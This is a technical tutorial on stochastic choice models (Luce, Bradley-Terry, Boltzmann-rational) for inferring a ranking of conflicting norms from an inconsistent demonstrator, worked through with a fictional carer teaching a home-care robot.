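# Stochastic choice models for a person who resolves the same norm conflict differently on different occasions

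## Norm conflicts, priorities and the record one person leaves

Stochastic choice models assign probabilities to the choices of a chooser who does not always pick the same option from the same set. They can be used in machines that learn by watching people. A person showing a home robot how to behave follows several rules that sometimes conflict, and may resolve the same conflict one way on Monday and the opposite way on Thursday. Five models (Luce, Bradley-Terry, Boltzmann-rational, Plackett-Luce and Mallows) turn a record of such choices into a ranking of the rules and a number for how consistently the person follows it.

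A *norm* is a rule that the person tries to follow. The person is the *demonstrator* and the machine is the *learner*. A *norm conflict* is a situation in which two or more norms apply and the demonstrator cannot follow them all. A *reversal* is an occasion when the demonstrator departs from their more frequent choice in a conflict. A *priority ordering* ranks the norms by which should take precedence when they conflict.

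### Norms as formulas

A learner can count violations of a norm only if somebody has written the norm down exactly. Linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, does this with ordinary propositional logic (and, or, not, if-then) plus a few operators for time. A formula in it is true or false of a whole sequence of states. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, used it to describe what a demonstrator is aiming at. The two work on human-robot interaction at Tufts University, and they went on to treat norm conflict both as a problem for an agent who must act and as a problem for a learner who watches. Three of the operators matter most:

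- $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$, "always": φ holds now and at every later time step.
- $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later time step.
- $\varphi\ \mathbf{U}\ \psi$, "until": ψ comes true at some point, and φ holds at every step before that.

The behaviour takes place in a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Each state has a label listing the propositions true in it, so any infinite run through the process either satisfies or violates a given formula.

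Kasenberg's *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (2018) defines a norm conflict as any situation in which the probability of obeying every norm at once is zero. Maximising that probability then gives an agent no guidance, because every policy scores zero. The problem is worse in standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, where two obligations that nobody can meet together imply that everything is obligatory.

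Conflicts soon appear when people write norms for a real machine. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes ALMI, a prototype home-care robot. One of its rules requires a call to emergency support soon after a smoke alarm. Another forbids the call for some minutes if the user has fallen and does not agree to it. A checking tool found that the rules conflict when the user falls, refuses the call, and a smoke alarm then goes off. The designers could fix this by shortening the ban, but rewording won't resolve every conflict. In a health-monitoring example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026), a patient at high risk asks for privacy. The rule for notifying a caregiver then conflicts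 with the rule for respecting the request, and somebody has to decide which norm matters more.

### Paying to suspend a norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, assign a positive *norm weight* to each norm's formula. At every time step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm removes that time step from the sequence over which its formula must hold, and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight.

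The skipping device comes from their 2017 paper on single formulas. There the violation cost of a run τ is the smallest discounted number of time steps that one would have to strike out for the formula to hold:

$$\mathrm{Viol}_{\varphi}(\tau)=\min_{J:\ \tau\setminus J\ \models\ \varphi}\ \sum_{t\in J}\gamma^{t}$$

Here $J$ is the set of skipped steps, and the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later violations count for less and keeps the sum finite. With several norms, the agent minimises the expected value of the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Viol}_{\varphi_i}(\tau)$. We call this total the *violation cost*.

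The test case is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms, weighted 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not talking to people while they are speaking, 200 for avoiding damage to itself, and 40,000 for not injuring people or letting them come to harm. The discount factor is 0.99. When the robot meets a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps, waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97 and vacuuming carries a penalty of 200, so it waits. When it meets broken glass, it sweeps the glass up despite the penalty of 200. A person wanders into the room with probability 0.125 per step, so leaving the glass for even one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001.

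In the last scenario the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and leaving the floor dirty for ever adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the penalty of 200 for sweeping up, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass. Some readers may see little moral wisdom in this choice, and the arithmetic supports them, because at a discount factor of 0.995 the penalty for the dirty floor alone is 200 and sweeping up becomes the better choice. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the discounting of future wrongs debatable.

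### Weights and strict priorities

Any set of weights fixes a rate of exchange between norms. With weights of 5 and 200, forty interrupted conversations count as much as one step of damage (leaving discounting aside). Under a *strict priority*, also called lexicographic, no amount of compliance with a lower norm justifies violating a higher one. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) gives each rule both a weight and a priority level. Weights settle trade-offs only between rules on the same level. In the paper's example, a shopping robot can afford only one of the two things its user wants. The rule against stealing is on the higher level, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch, however large the weight on bringing everything home.

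A rulebook, a formalism from *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), is a set of rules with a priority relation among them. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a behaviour violates it. Wongpiromsarn (2026) explains in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that giving all rules equal rank corresponds to the usual weighted sum, and ranking them completely gives the lexicographic order. For a car merging onto a highway, avoiding a collision ranks strictly above keeping a three-second gap.

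Very uneven weights can approximate a strict priority. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) builds on the fact that, as the lower weights become negligible beside the higher ones, the weighted sum comes to order any two decisions as the strict ranking does. The vacuum robot's weights only partly achieve this. Breaking the other three norms at every step for ever carries a total penalty of (1 + 5 + 200) × 100 = 20,600, which is less than the 40,000 for one immediate injury, so no combination of lesser violations outweighs a certain immediate injury. But a 50 per cent risk of that injury carries an expected penalty of only 20,000, which enough lesser violations can outweigh. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) still encodes priority between norms by weighting their violations, and leaves the designer to pick weights that match the intended priorities.

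### A carer and three norms

Suppose a carer demonstrates to a home-care robot how to look after one patient. He and his numbers are fictional. He tries to follow three norms:

- **S**, stay with the patient while she stands: $\mathbf{G}(\textit{standing}\to\textit{withPatient})$
- **P**, do not enter an occupied bathroom: $\mathbf{G}(\textit{occupied}\to\neg\textit{enter})$
- **T**, deliver medicine on time: $\mathbf{G}(\textit{due}\to(\neg\textit{late}\ \mathbf{U}\ \textit{delivered}))$

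In T, *due* marks the moment a dose falls due, and *late* is true from the deadline onward for as long as the dose is undelivered.

Each pair can conflict. The robot watches ten occasions of each conflict, with these results:

| Conflict | Situation | Carer's choices |
|---|---|---|
| S against P | The patient stands up inside the bathroom | S 8 times, P twice |
| P against T | She is sitting in the bathroom when a dose is due | P 7 times, T 3 times |
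| S against T | She is standing, and the medicine is in another room | S 9 times, T once |

The wording of a formula affects how much a violation counts. Each time step the patient stands alone counts as one violation of S, whereas each entry counts as one violation of P, however long the carer stays inside. Striking out the single step at which the dose fell due satisfies T, so a dose an hour late counts no more than a dose a minute late. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, concede that how bad it is to break a real moral norm probably does not depend mainly on duration. For simplicity, suppose that the patient stands for one time step at a time and that there is no discounting, so each violation counts as one unit.

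*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports two studies of how often people reverse themselves, in which participants faced the same kidney-allocation choices over up to ten sessions.

### Working back from behaviour

The robot has the formulas and the behaviour and must infer the weights, or at least their ordering, which is the inverse of planning. Kasenberg and Scheutz look for the weights under which optimal norm-following comes closest to the observed behaviour. They make the weights sum to one, since multiplying all of them by a constant changes no decision.

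Even a perfectly consistent demonstrator's behavior does not determine the exact weights of the norms. In one test, an agent on a three-by-three grid had one norm for staying in a good cell and another for avoiding a bad cell on the way. Its route changed only when the ratio of the avoidance weight to the staying weight crossed roughly 1.82, 9.5 or 14. The algorithm recovered weights of 0.668 for staying and 0.332 for avoidance from a demonstrator whose weights were both 0.5, and the two sets of weights produce the same route.

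An inconsistent demonstrator raises a different problem, because no strict ordering of the norms can explain all the choices. If the carer always minimises violation cost, keeping S over P means that $w_S$ is at least as large as $w_P$, and keeping P over S means that $w_P$ is at least as large as $w_S$. Three norms allow six orderings, and the best of them, S then P then T, matches 24 of the carer's 30 choices. A deterministic model gives the other six choices probability zero, and even one such choice is enough to give the whole record probability zero.

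Equal weights can explain why the carer's choices vary, since either choice is then optimal, but they hide his priorities. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume an optimal demonstrator, so their algorithm treats any action seen at least once in a state as permissible there and spreads probability evenly over the permissible actions. Applied to the carer's choices, this step turns eight against two into one against one, and does the same to the other two conflicts. It removes his priorities from the data before the weights are fitted, so the best-fitting weights are one third each.

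A learner that infers which norms exist can fail more abruptly. The basic method in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) permanently removes an obligation from the list of candidates after one violation. The paper addresses this by counting the occasions for and against each candidate and applying a threshold to the ratio. Counting is the right approach, but the threshold decides only whether a norm exists. The carer keeps S on 17 of the 20 conflict occasions and T on 4. A learner that used only those occasions and required more compliance than violation would discard T, even if the carer delivers every dose on time when there is no conflict.

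### Log odds and likelihood

A probabilistic model retains the counts. Let $p$ be the probability that the carer keeps S when S and P conflict, and assume that $p$ is the same on every occasion and that the occasions are independent. The *odds* are $p/(1-p)$, and the *log odds* are their natural logarithm. Replacing probabilities with observed shares gives ln(8/2) = 1.39 for S over P, ln(7/3) = 0.85 for P over T and ln(9/1) = 2.20 for S over T. Log odds of zero mean an even split, and reversing the order of the two norms changes only the sign.

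The *likelihood* of a value of $p$ is the probability that it gives to the choices actually observed. For a particular sequence of eight choices for S and two for P,

$$L(p)=p^{8}(1-p)^{2}.$$

The likelihood $L=p^8(1-p)^2$ is 0.00098 at $p=0.5$, 0.0067 at $p=0.8$, 0.0043 at $p=0.9$ and zero at $p=1$, the deterministic case. *Maximum likelihood* estimation uses the value of $p$ at which $L$ is largest. The logarithm of $L$ is $8\ln p+2\ln(1-p)$, whose slope $8/p-2/(1-p)$ is zero at $p=0.8$, the observed share.

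Doing this separately for all three conflicts gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, with a total log-likelihood of −14.36. This is the highest value that any model with three constant probabilities can reach on this record. Tossing a coin for every choice would give −20.79. However, ten occasions are few, and a carer with no preference between P and T would still keep P seven or more times in about 17 per cent of such records.

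### Two accounts of a reversal

Three separate probabilities describe the carer without yet giving him priorities. To get those, a model needs some account of why he reverses himself.

The person may give each norm a fixed weight but compare the weights imperfectly. Haste, fatigue or a misjudged risk disturbs the comparison, and he sometimes follows the norm with the lower weight. A reversal is then a kind of error, and a nine-to-one split between his choices suggests a larger difference in weight than a seven-to-three split. The Luce, Bradley-Terry and Boltzmann-rational models formalise this noisy comparison.

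Alternatively, he may have a complete ordering of the norms on each occasion and apply it without error, but the ordering may change from one occasion to the next. On the day he enters the bathroom late with the medicine in mind, he ranks punctuality above privacy. The Plackett-Luce and Mallows models assign probabilities to whole orderings, and the learner estimates which orderings are common.

The accounts differ on whether the carer's choices can form a cycle within a single occasion. Suppose all three pairwise conflicts arise on one morning. If he makes three independent noisy comparisons, favouring S over P with probability 0.8, P over T with probability 0.7 and S over T with probability 0.9, then the cycle S over P, P over T and T over S has probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.056. The opposite cycle has probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054, so about 11 per cent of such mornings would contain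 a cycle. If he draws one ordering and keeps to it all morning, cycles cannot occur. Each of the carer's 30 recorded occasions contains only one conflict, so the record includes no morning with all three.

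## Luce and Bradley-Terry: from counts of choices to a priority scale

The carer's record gives three separate probabilities for three norms, but for ten norms it would give 45, one for every pair, and these could contradict one another. The Luce and Bradley-Terry models replace the separate probabilities with one number per norm. These numbers rank the norms, and the distances between them determine how often the carer reverses himself.

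### Luce's choice axiom

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce published his choice axiom in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Let $P_A(x)$ be the probability that a person picks option $x$ from the set $A$, and let $B$ be a smaller set inside $A$ that contains $x$. The axiom requires that

$$P_A(x)=P_A(B)\,P_B(x),$$

where $P_A(B)$ is the probability that the pick from $A$ is one of the members of $B$. Picking $x$ from the large set is then exactly as probable as landing somewhere in $B$ and afterwards picking $x$ from $B$ alone.

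The carer's options are the norms he could keep. Suppose that when all three norms conflict, he keeps S 72 per cent of the time, P 18 per cent and T 10 per cent. He keeps S or P in 90 per cent of these cases. The axiom therefore implies that when only S and P conflict, he keeps S with probability 0.72/0.90 = 0.8.

The general formula takes three steps:

1. Let $U$ be the set of all options, and assume that each has a positive probability of being the one picked from it. Call this probability the option's *strength*, $v(x)=P_U(x)$.
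2. Apply the axiom with $A=U$. This gives $v(x)=P_U(B)\,P_B(x)$, and $P_U(B)$ is the sum of the strengths of the options in $B$.
3. Divide by that sum:

$$P_B(x)=\frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y\in B}v(y)}.$$

Multiplying every strength by 100 scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so strengths of 72, 18 and 10 describe the carer as well as 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10 do. The probabilities determine the ratio of any two strengths, leaving only the common factor to be chosen by convention. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, which makes each strength equal to the odds of beating an average competitor.

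Luce's rule needs the assumption of positive probabilities because it cannot describe someone who always keeps S over T but sometimes keeps T over P. If the carer never kept T against S, the formula would give T a strength of zero, and then he could never keep T against P either. But he keeps T against P three times in ten.

Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another gives

$$\frac{P_B(x)}{P_B(y)}=\frac{v(x)}{v(y)},$$

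and the set $B$ has dropped out. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available. It is a real claim about the carer, and it could be false. Suppose that the patient is more likely to faint when her medicine is overdue. Then a dose falling due while she stands in the bathroom gives him an extra reason to go in, and the odds of S against P rise because T has joined the conflict. Options that nearly duplicate each other cause a different failure, which matters more when the options are whole courses of behaviour.

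Luce calculated that a reliable test of his axiom would need very large samples. Breitmoser (2018), in *The axiomatic foundation of logit*, derives the exponential form of the rule, known as logit, from independence of irrelevant alternatives and a few further conditions. Two of these conditions are that relabelling the options makes no difference and that changing the utility of a third option makes no difference. His review of the behavioural evidence suggests that both conditions fail in typical experiments.

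The carer's record contains no three-way conflicts, so it cannot test independence of irrelevant alternatives. It can still test Luce's rule, because *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, by Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, gives conditions for the rule that apply to any collection of choice sets, including one made up only of pairs. For three norms seen only in pairs, the rule holds exactly when the odds of S against P, multiplied by the odds of P against T, equal the odds of S against T.

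### The two-option case

When $B$ contains only norms $i$ and $j$, Luce's formula becomes

$$p_{ij}=\frac{v_i}{v_i+v_j}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which is older than the axiom. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929 and called the parameters *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Most of its terminology still comes from sport, so a norm that the carer keeps in a conflict would be called the winner of a game.

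Writing each strength as an exponential, $v_i=e^{s_i}$, turns the ratio into a difference:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}},\qquad \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=s_i-s_j.$$

The number $s_i$ is the norm's *score*. The log odds of keeping one norm over another equal the difference between their scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the odds.

Gaps between norms on the scale add up, so the log odds of S over T must equal the log odds of S over P plus those of P over T. The carer's observed shares give 1.39 and 0.85, which sum to 2.23 when rounded only after adding, against 2.20 for S over T directly. With three norms, this is the only restriction the model imposes. It also makes the two possible cycles in a morning of three independent comparisons equally probable, and the carer's probabilities for them were 0.056 and 0.054. The carer's figures fit this closely because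 they are invented; a real person's counts could deviate much more.

The model is also consistent with treating a reversal as the result of a noisy comparison. Suppose that on each occasion an independent random disturbance shifts each norm's score, and the carer keeps the norm with the higher disturbed score. If the disturbances follow the *double exponential* distribution, for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$, the choice probabilities are exactly Luce's. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows that other distributions produce the same probabilities for pairs, and that choices among three options are needed to identify the double exponential. We therefore could not infer the distribution of the carer's disturbances from pairwise choices alone, even if the Bradley-Terry model fitted them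 perfectly.

A strength differs from a norm weight in Kasenberg and Scheutz's sense, because their weights are penalties for violations, which an agent adds up over time. A strength of 9 against a strength of 1 means only that the carer keeps the stronger norm nine times out of ten when the two conflict. The scores also have no separate noise parameter, so a wide gap may mean that S matters much more to him than P or that he chooses very consistently, and counts like these cannot distinguish the two.

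### Fitting the carer's counts

Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of conflicts between norms $i$ and $j$, and let $W_i$ be the number of times that the carer kept norm $i$. If the occasions are independent, the log-likelihood of the whole record is

$$\ln L=\sum_i W_i s_i-\sum_{i<j}n_{ij}\ln\!\left(e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}\right).$$

Setting its slope with respect to each score to zero gives one equation per norm:

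$$W_i=\sum_{j\ne i}n_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The right-hand side is the expected number of wins for norm $i$. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, say that the observed and expected numbers of wins must be equal. The carer kept S 17 times (8 + 9), P 9 times (2 + 7) and T 4 times (3 + 1).

With ten occasions of each conflict, these equations are simple enough to solve by hand. The 17 wins for S require the fitted probabilities of S over P and S over T to add up to 1.7. The 9 wins for P require the probability of P over T to be 0.1 less than the probability of S over P. Every solution therefore has the form

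$$p_{SP}=0.8-d,\qquad p_{PT}=0.7-d,\qquad p_{ST}=0.9+d$$

for some number $d$, and the log odds must add up. At $d=0$ the first two sum to 2.234 and the third is 2.197, a slight mismatch. Setting $d=0.0016$ removes it.

| Conflict | Carer's choices | Fitted score gap | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| S over P | 8 of 10 | 1.38 | 79.8% |
| P over T | 7 of 10 | 0.84 | 69.8% |
| S over T | 9 of 10 | 2.22 | 90.2% |

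With T's score set to zero, P scores 0.84 and S scores 2.22, which correspond to strengths of 1 for T, 2.3 for P and 9.2 for S. The log-likelihood is −14.364, against −14.363 for three unrelated probabilities, so two free numbers describe the carer's choices practically as well as three.

For longer lists of norms a computer solves the equations by repetition. Zermelo's method starts with any positive strengths and replaces each in turn by

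$$v_i'=\frac{W_i}{\sum_{j\ne i} n_{ij}/(v_i+v_j)}.$$

It always reaches the maximum when one exists, though often slowly. Newman rearranges the same equations into

$$v_i'=\frac{\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,v_j/(v_i+v_j)}{\sum_{j} w_{ji}/(v_i+v_j)},$$

where $w_{ij}$ counts the times that $i$ won against $j$, and finds it more than a hundred times faster in some cases. Starting with all three strengths at 1 and updating S, P and T in that order, two rounds of Zermelo's method put the ratio of S to P at 2.26. Two rounds of Newman's put it at 4.10, already close to the final 3.96. Both belong to a family of methods with one adjustable number, and *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) cites Newman's version as typically the fastest of them. With three norms the difference hardly matters.

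The likelihood depends on the record only through the win totals and the number of times each pair met. When every pair has met equally often, the scores have the same order as the totals. If norm $i$ has a higher score than norm $j$, it has the better chance when the two meet and a better chance than $j$ against every other norm, so its expected wins are higher. At the maximum-likelihood scores, expected wins equal observed wins, so its observed total must be higher too. A learner that needs only the carer's ordering could read S, P, T off the totals 17, 9 and 4 without fitting the model.

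This shortcut fails when some conflicts are more common than others. Medicine is due every day, so suppose the robot faces P against T a hundred times, with the same 70 to 30 split, and each of the other two conflicts ten times. The totals become 72 for P, 31 for T and 17 for S, which would rank safety last. The fitted scores barely change, and safety still ranks first.

### How little ten occasions settle

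The S-P conflict taken alone gives log odds of 1.39. The standard error of log odds is roughly the square root of the sum of one over each count, here $\sqrt{1/8+1/2}=0.79$. A rough 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from −0.16 to 2.94. The carer's long-run rate of keeping S could therefore be anywhere from 46 per cent, a slight preference for privacy, to 95 per cent.

The joint fit does somewhat better because each conflict carries information about the others. If S beats T more often than P does, that is indirect evidence that S ranks above P.

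| Score gap | Interval from that conflict alone | Interval from the joint fit |
|---|---|---|
| S over P | −0.16 to 2.94 | 0.06 to 2.69 |
| P over T | −0.51 to 2.20 | −0.36 to 2.04 |
| S over T | 0.13 to 4.26 | 0.75 to 3.68 |

The thirty observed choices therefore establish fairly well that S ranks above T, but they only just establish that S ranks above P, and they don't settle the order of P and T. The intervals are approximate with counts this small, so an end point of 0.06 is not very reliable. The narrower intervals in the last column also depend on the assumption that gaps add up. If this carer had no single scale, his choices between S and T would be poor evidence about S and P.

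The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of occasions, so halving it takes four times as many occasions. If the robot saw P conflict with T thirty times and the carer kept P on 21 of them, the interval from that conflict alone would run from 0.07 to 1.63. If the conflict arose once a week, observing it thirty times would take more than half a year.

### A perfect record

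Suppose the carer had kept S over P on all ten occasions and the robot had seen no other conflicts. The likelihood is then $p_{SP}^{10}$, which is 0.28 at a score gap of 2, 0.83 at a gap of 4 and 0.98 at a gap of 6. It rises towards 1 as the gap grows but never reaches it, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite. A program that searches for the maximum will produce larger and larger scores until it reaches its limit on the number of steps. Butler and Whelan note that the lack of a finite estimate is the usual reason a program reaches that limit.

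The estimate can be infinite even when the carer is not perfectly consistent. Someone who keeps S 95 per cent of the time will keep it all ten times in about 60 per cent of such records. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, study data of this kind, in which some probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and some pairs may never be compared. They relate the existence of a finite estimate to both those probabilities and which pairs are compared.

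Other conflicts can keep the estimate finite. L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that all the estimates are finite unless the competitors can be split into two groups, one of which won every game between them. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) treats Ford's condition as necessary and sufficient for a unique finite estimate, once a convention has set the scale. Suppose the carer had chosen S over P 10 times out of 10, and the other two conflicts were unchanged. S would still have lost once to T, when he left the patient standing to fetch her medicine, and T would still have lost seven times to P. Together these losses rule out such a split, so the fitted gap between S and P is finite. It is 2.70, which corresponds to choosing S over P 94 per cent of the time.

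If he had kept S on that occasion too, S would have won every conflict and its score would be infinite. Butler and Whelan give a way to find such cases before fitting. They draw an arrow from each norm to every norm it has beaten at least once. If arrows lead from one norm to another and back, perhaps through other norms, the fitted probability that the first beats the second lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead only from the first to the second, that probability is 1. P and T would still have a fitted rate of 70 per cent, while S would rank above both with no finite gap between its score and theirs.

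A *prior*, a probability distribution over the scores that the learner adopts before seeing any choices, keeps the estimates finite. Newman argues for one that treats every chance of beating an average competitor, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. For each norm it contributes the factor

$$\frac{v}{(1+v)^2}=\frac{v}{1+v}\cdot\frac{1}{1+v},$$

which is the likelihood of one win and one loss against an opponent of strength 1. Every norm thus starts with an imaginary defeat on its record, and no score can run off to infinity. The learner then takes the scores that are most probable given both the prior and the choices. For ten wins out of ten in a single conflict this gives a gap of 2.76, or 94 per cent. For eight out of ten it pulls the gap in from 1.39 to 1.21.

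The figure of 2.76 depends a good deal on the choice of prior. Adding half an imaginary choice to each side, another common correction, gives $\ln(10.5/0.5)=3.04$. Ten out of ten does establish a lower limit on the carer's true rate, since a carer whose rate was below 74 per cent would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. We cannot tell from the record how far above that limit his rate lies.

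### One person on many occasions

The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the separate choices, which assumes they are independent. That assumption is harder to satisfy here than in a chess tournament, where the games usually involve many people, because all thirty choices come from the same man. A carer who feels bad about entering the bathroom on Monday may wait outside on Tuesday to make up for it. Or he may repeat his last choice out of habit, in which case ten occasions provide less evidence than ten independent ones would, and the intervals above are too narrow.

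The scores must also stay the same. Suppose the two occasions on which the carer stayed out of the bathroom were the last two, after the patient had complained about his coming in. The counts are still eight and two, so the fit is the same as if those occasions had been scattered at random. Yet his present rate of keeping S over P may be close to zero. A learner who looked at the order of the choices as well as their totals would at least see that something had changed.

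Circumstances can tilt a choice without changing anyone's priorities. Butler and Whelan describe an extension for home advantage in sport, and for taste tests in which people favour whatever they try first. A factor $\gamma$ multiplies the strength of the competitor with the advantage:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{\gamma v_i}{\gamma v_i+v_j}.$$

For the carer, the advantage might go to the norm he is already acting on when the conflict begins. If S is four times as strong as P and $\gamma=2$, he follows S 89 per cent of the time when he is at the patient's side and 67 per cent of the time when he is waiting outside the door. A learner that ignored where he was standing would treat some of that difference as noise.

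In the Bradley-Terry model, reversals become rarer as the gap between two norms grows. They occur in 50 per cent of conflicts at a gap of 0, 27 per cent at 1, 12 per cent at 2 and under 5 per cent at 3. This is plausible if reversals come from misjudging which norm matters more, since that is easier to get wrong when the norms are close. It is less plausible if they come from inattention. A carer who fails to notice one of the norms 15 per cent of the time might reverse himself at that rate in every conflict, however far apart the norms are. If he chose the higher norm 17 times out of 20 in each of the three conflicts, the model would rank the norms correctly but give rates of 78, 78 and 92 per cent instead of the observed 85 per cent in each.

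### Stochastic transitivity

Additive gaps have a consequence that a learner can check without fitting any scores. Suppose that the carer keeps S over P at least half the time, and P over T at least half the time. Both gaps are then zero or more, and the gap from S to T, which is their sum, is at least as large as either. Hence

$$p_{ST}\ \ge\ \max(p_{SP},\,p_{PT}).$$

This condition is called *strong stochastic transitivity*. The weak version requires only that $p_{ST}$ be at least one half. The carer's choices satisfy the strong version, since 90 per cent exceeds both 80 and 70.

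If one choice in each conflict changes, he keeps S over P nine times out of ten, P over T eight times and S over T eight times. The win totals are still 17, 9 and 4, so the scores and the fitted rates of 80, 70 and 90 per cent are unchanged. The observed rates, however, are now 90, 80 and 80 per cent. They violate strong transitivity because the rate for S over T is lower than the rate for S over P. This violation can't be detected from the scores, so a learner has to compare the fitted rates with the counts for each pair.

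Even then, ten occasions per conflict are too few to reject the model. A standard test doubles the difference in log-likelihood between the Bradley-Terry fit and three free probabilities, and rejects the model at the 5 per cent level if the result exceeds 3.84. For these counts the result is 2.21. With twenty occasions per conflict and the same shares, it would be 4.42, which is enough to reject the model.

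Strong transitivity can fail because some pairs are harder to compare than others. Safety and privacy clash at the same bathroom door, in front of the same patient. Safety and punctuality have less in common, so the carer may choose between them less consistently even though the difference in importance is greater. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) proposes a model in which each probability depends on the difference in value between two options divided by a measure of how different in kind they are. Unlike Bradley-Terry, this model would allow a rate of 85 per cent for S over T when the rates for the other two conflicts are 90 and 80 per cent.

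A violation of weak transitivity is more serious, because no ordering of the norms then agrees with the majority choice in every conflict. It still does not show that the carer has cyclical priorities on any given day. Suppose that each morning he adopts one of three orderings with equal probability: S-P-T, P-T-S or T-S-P. Over many mornings, he keeps S over P, P over T, and T over S, each two-thirds of the time. *Transitivity of preferences* re-examines the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 data on intransitive choice, together with more than 20 other studies, and finds much of the evidence compatible with people or animals who switch between transitive orderings. A cycle in the carer's long-run rates would rule out a fixed set of Bradley-Terry scores, but he could still follow a consistent ranking each day.

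## Boltzmann-rational demonstrators: conflicts resolved through behaviour

The Bradley-Terry fit used a table of which norm the carer kept on each occasion. A robot in the patient's home sees only behaviour, such as a man walking to a bathroom door, stopping, and then either going in or waiting. Boltzmann-rational models assign probabilities to this behaviour directly. The norms affect those probabilities through the violation cost, so nobody has to label which norm was kept on each occasion.

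### Probabilities for whole trajectories

A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as everything that happens between the moment the patient stands up and the moment she sits down again. Let $C(\tau)$ be its violation cost. In the trajectory form of the model, the carer produces trajectory τ with probability

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{-\beta C(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{-\beta C(\tau')}},$$

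where the sum runs over every trajectory open to him. The number β is the *inverse temperature*. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the cheapest. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the formula back to Luce's choice rule, with whole trajectories as the options and an exponential of the reward as each option's strength. Here the reward is minus the violation cost.

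Suppose the patient stands up in the bathroom and the carer has only two trajectories. Going in breaks P once and costs $w_P$. Staying out leaves her standing alone for one step and costs $w_S$. The probability that he goes in, and so keeps S, is

$$\frac{e^{-\beta w_P}}{e^{-\beta w_P}+e^{-\beta w_S}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(w_S-w_P)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of β times the difference in violation cost. With β = 1 and weights of 3.2 for S, 1.8 for P and 1 for T, the gap is 1.4 between S and P, 0.8 between P and T, and 2.2 between S and T. The carer therefore keeps S over P 80 per cent of the time, P over T 69 per cent and S over T 90 per cent. Other weights with the same differences fit his record equally well.

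The trajectory form also covers cases that a table of wins and losses leaves out. If the patient is going to stand for two steps, the penalty is 6.4 for staying out and still 1.8 for going in, so these weights predict that the carer goes in 99 per cent of the time. If delivering a dose on time means entering the bathroom twice, he can keep T only by breaking P by two units, so he is predicted to respect her privacy 93 per cent of the time instead of 69.

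The same formula can also be derived without assuming that the carer makes mistakes. The *entropy* of a distribution, $-\sum p\ln p$, is largest when the probability is spread evenly. If the learner knows only how often the carer violates each norm on average, the principle of maximum entropy selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that reproduce these averages. That distribution has the exponential form, and the multipliers that enforce the averages are β times the norm weights. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify the principle on the grounds that it minimises the worst-case expected penalty for bad predictions over all distributions consistent with the data. Under this derivation, the fitted weights summarise the carer's record, whatever caused its variation.

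### Probabilities for single actions

The trajectory form treats the carer as settling his whole course at once. The action form applies the exponential rule to each decision as it comes. Let $K(s,a)$ be the expected violation cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Then

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{-\beta K(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\beta K(s,a')}}.$$

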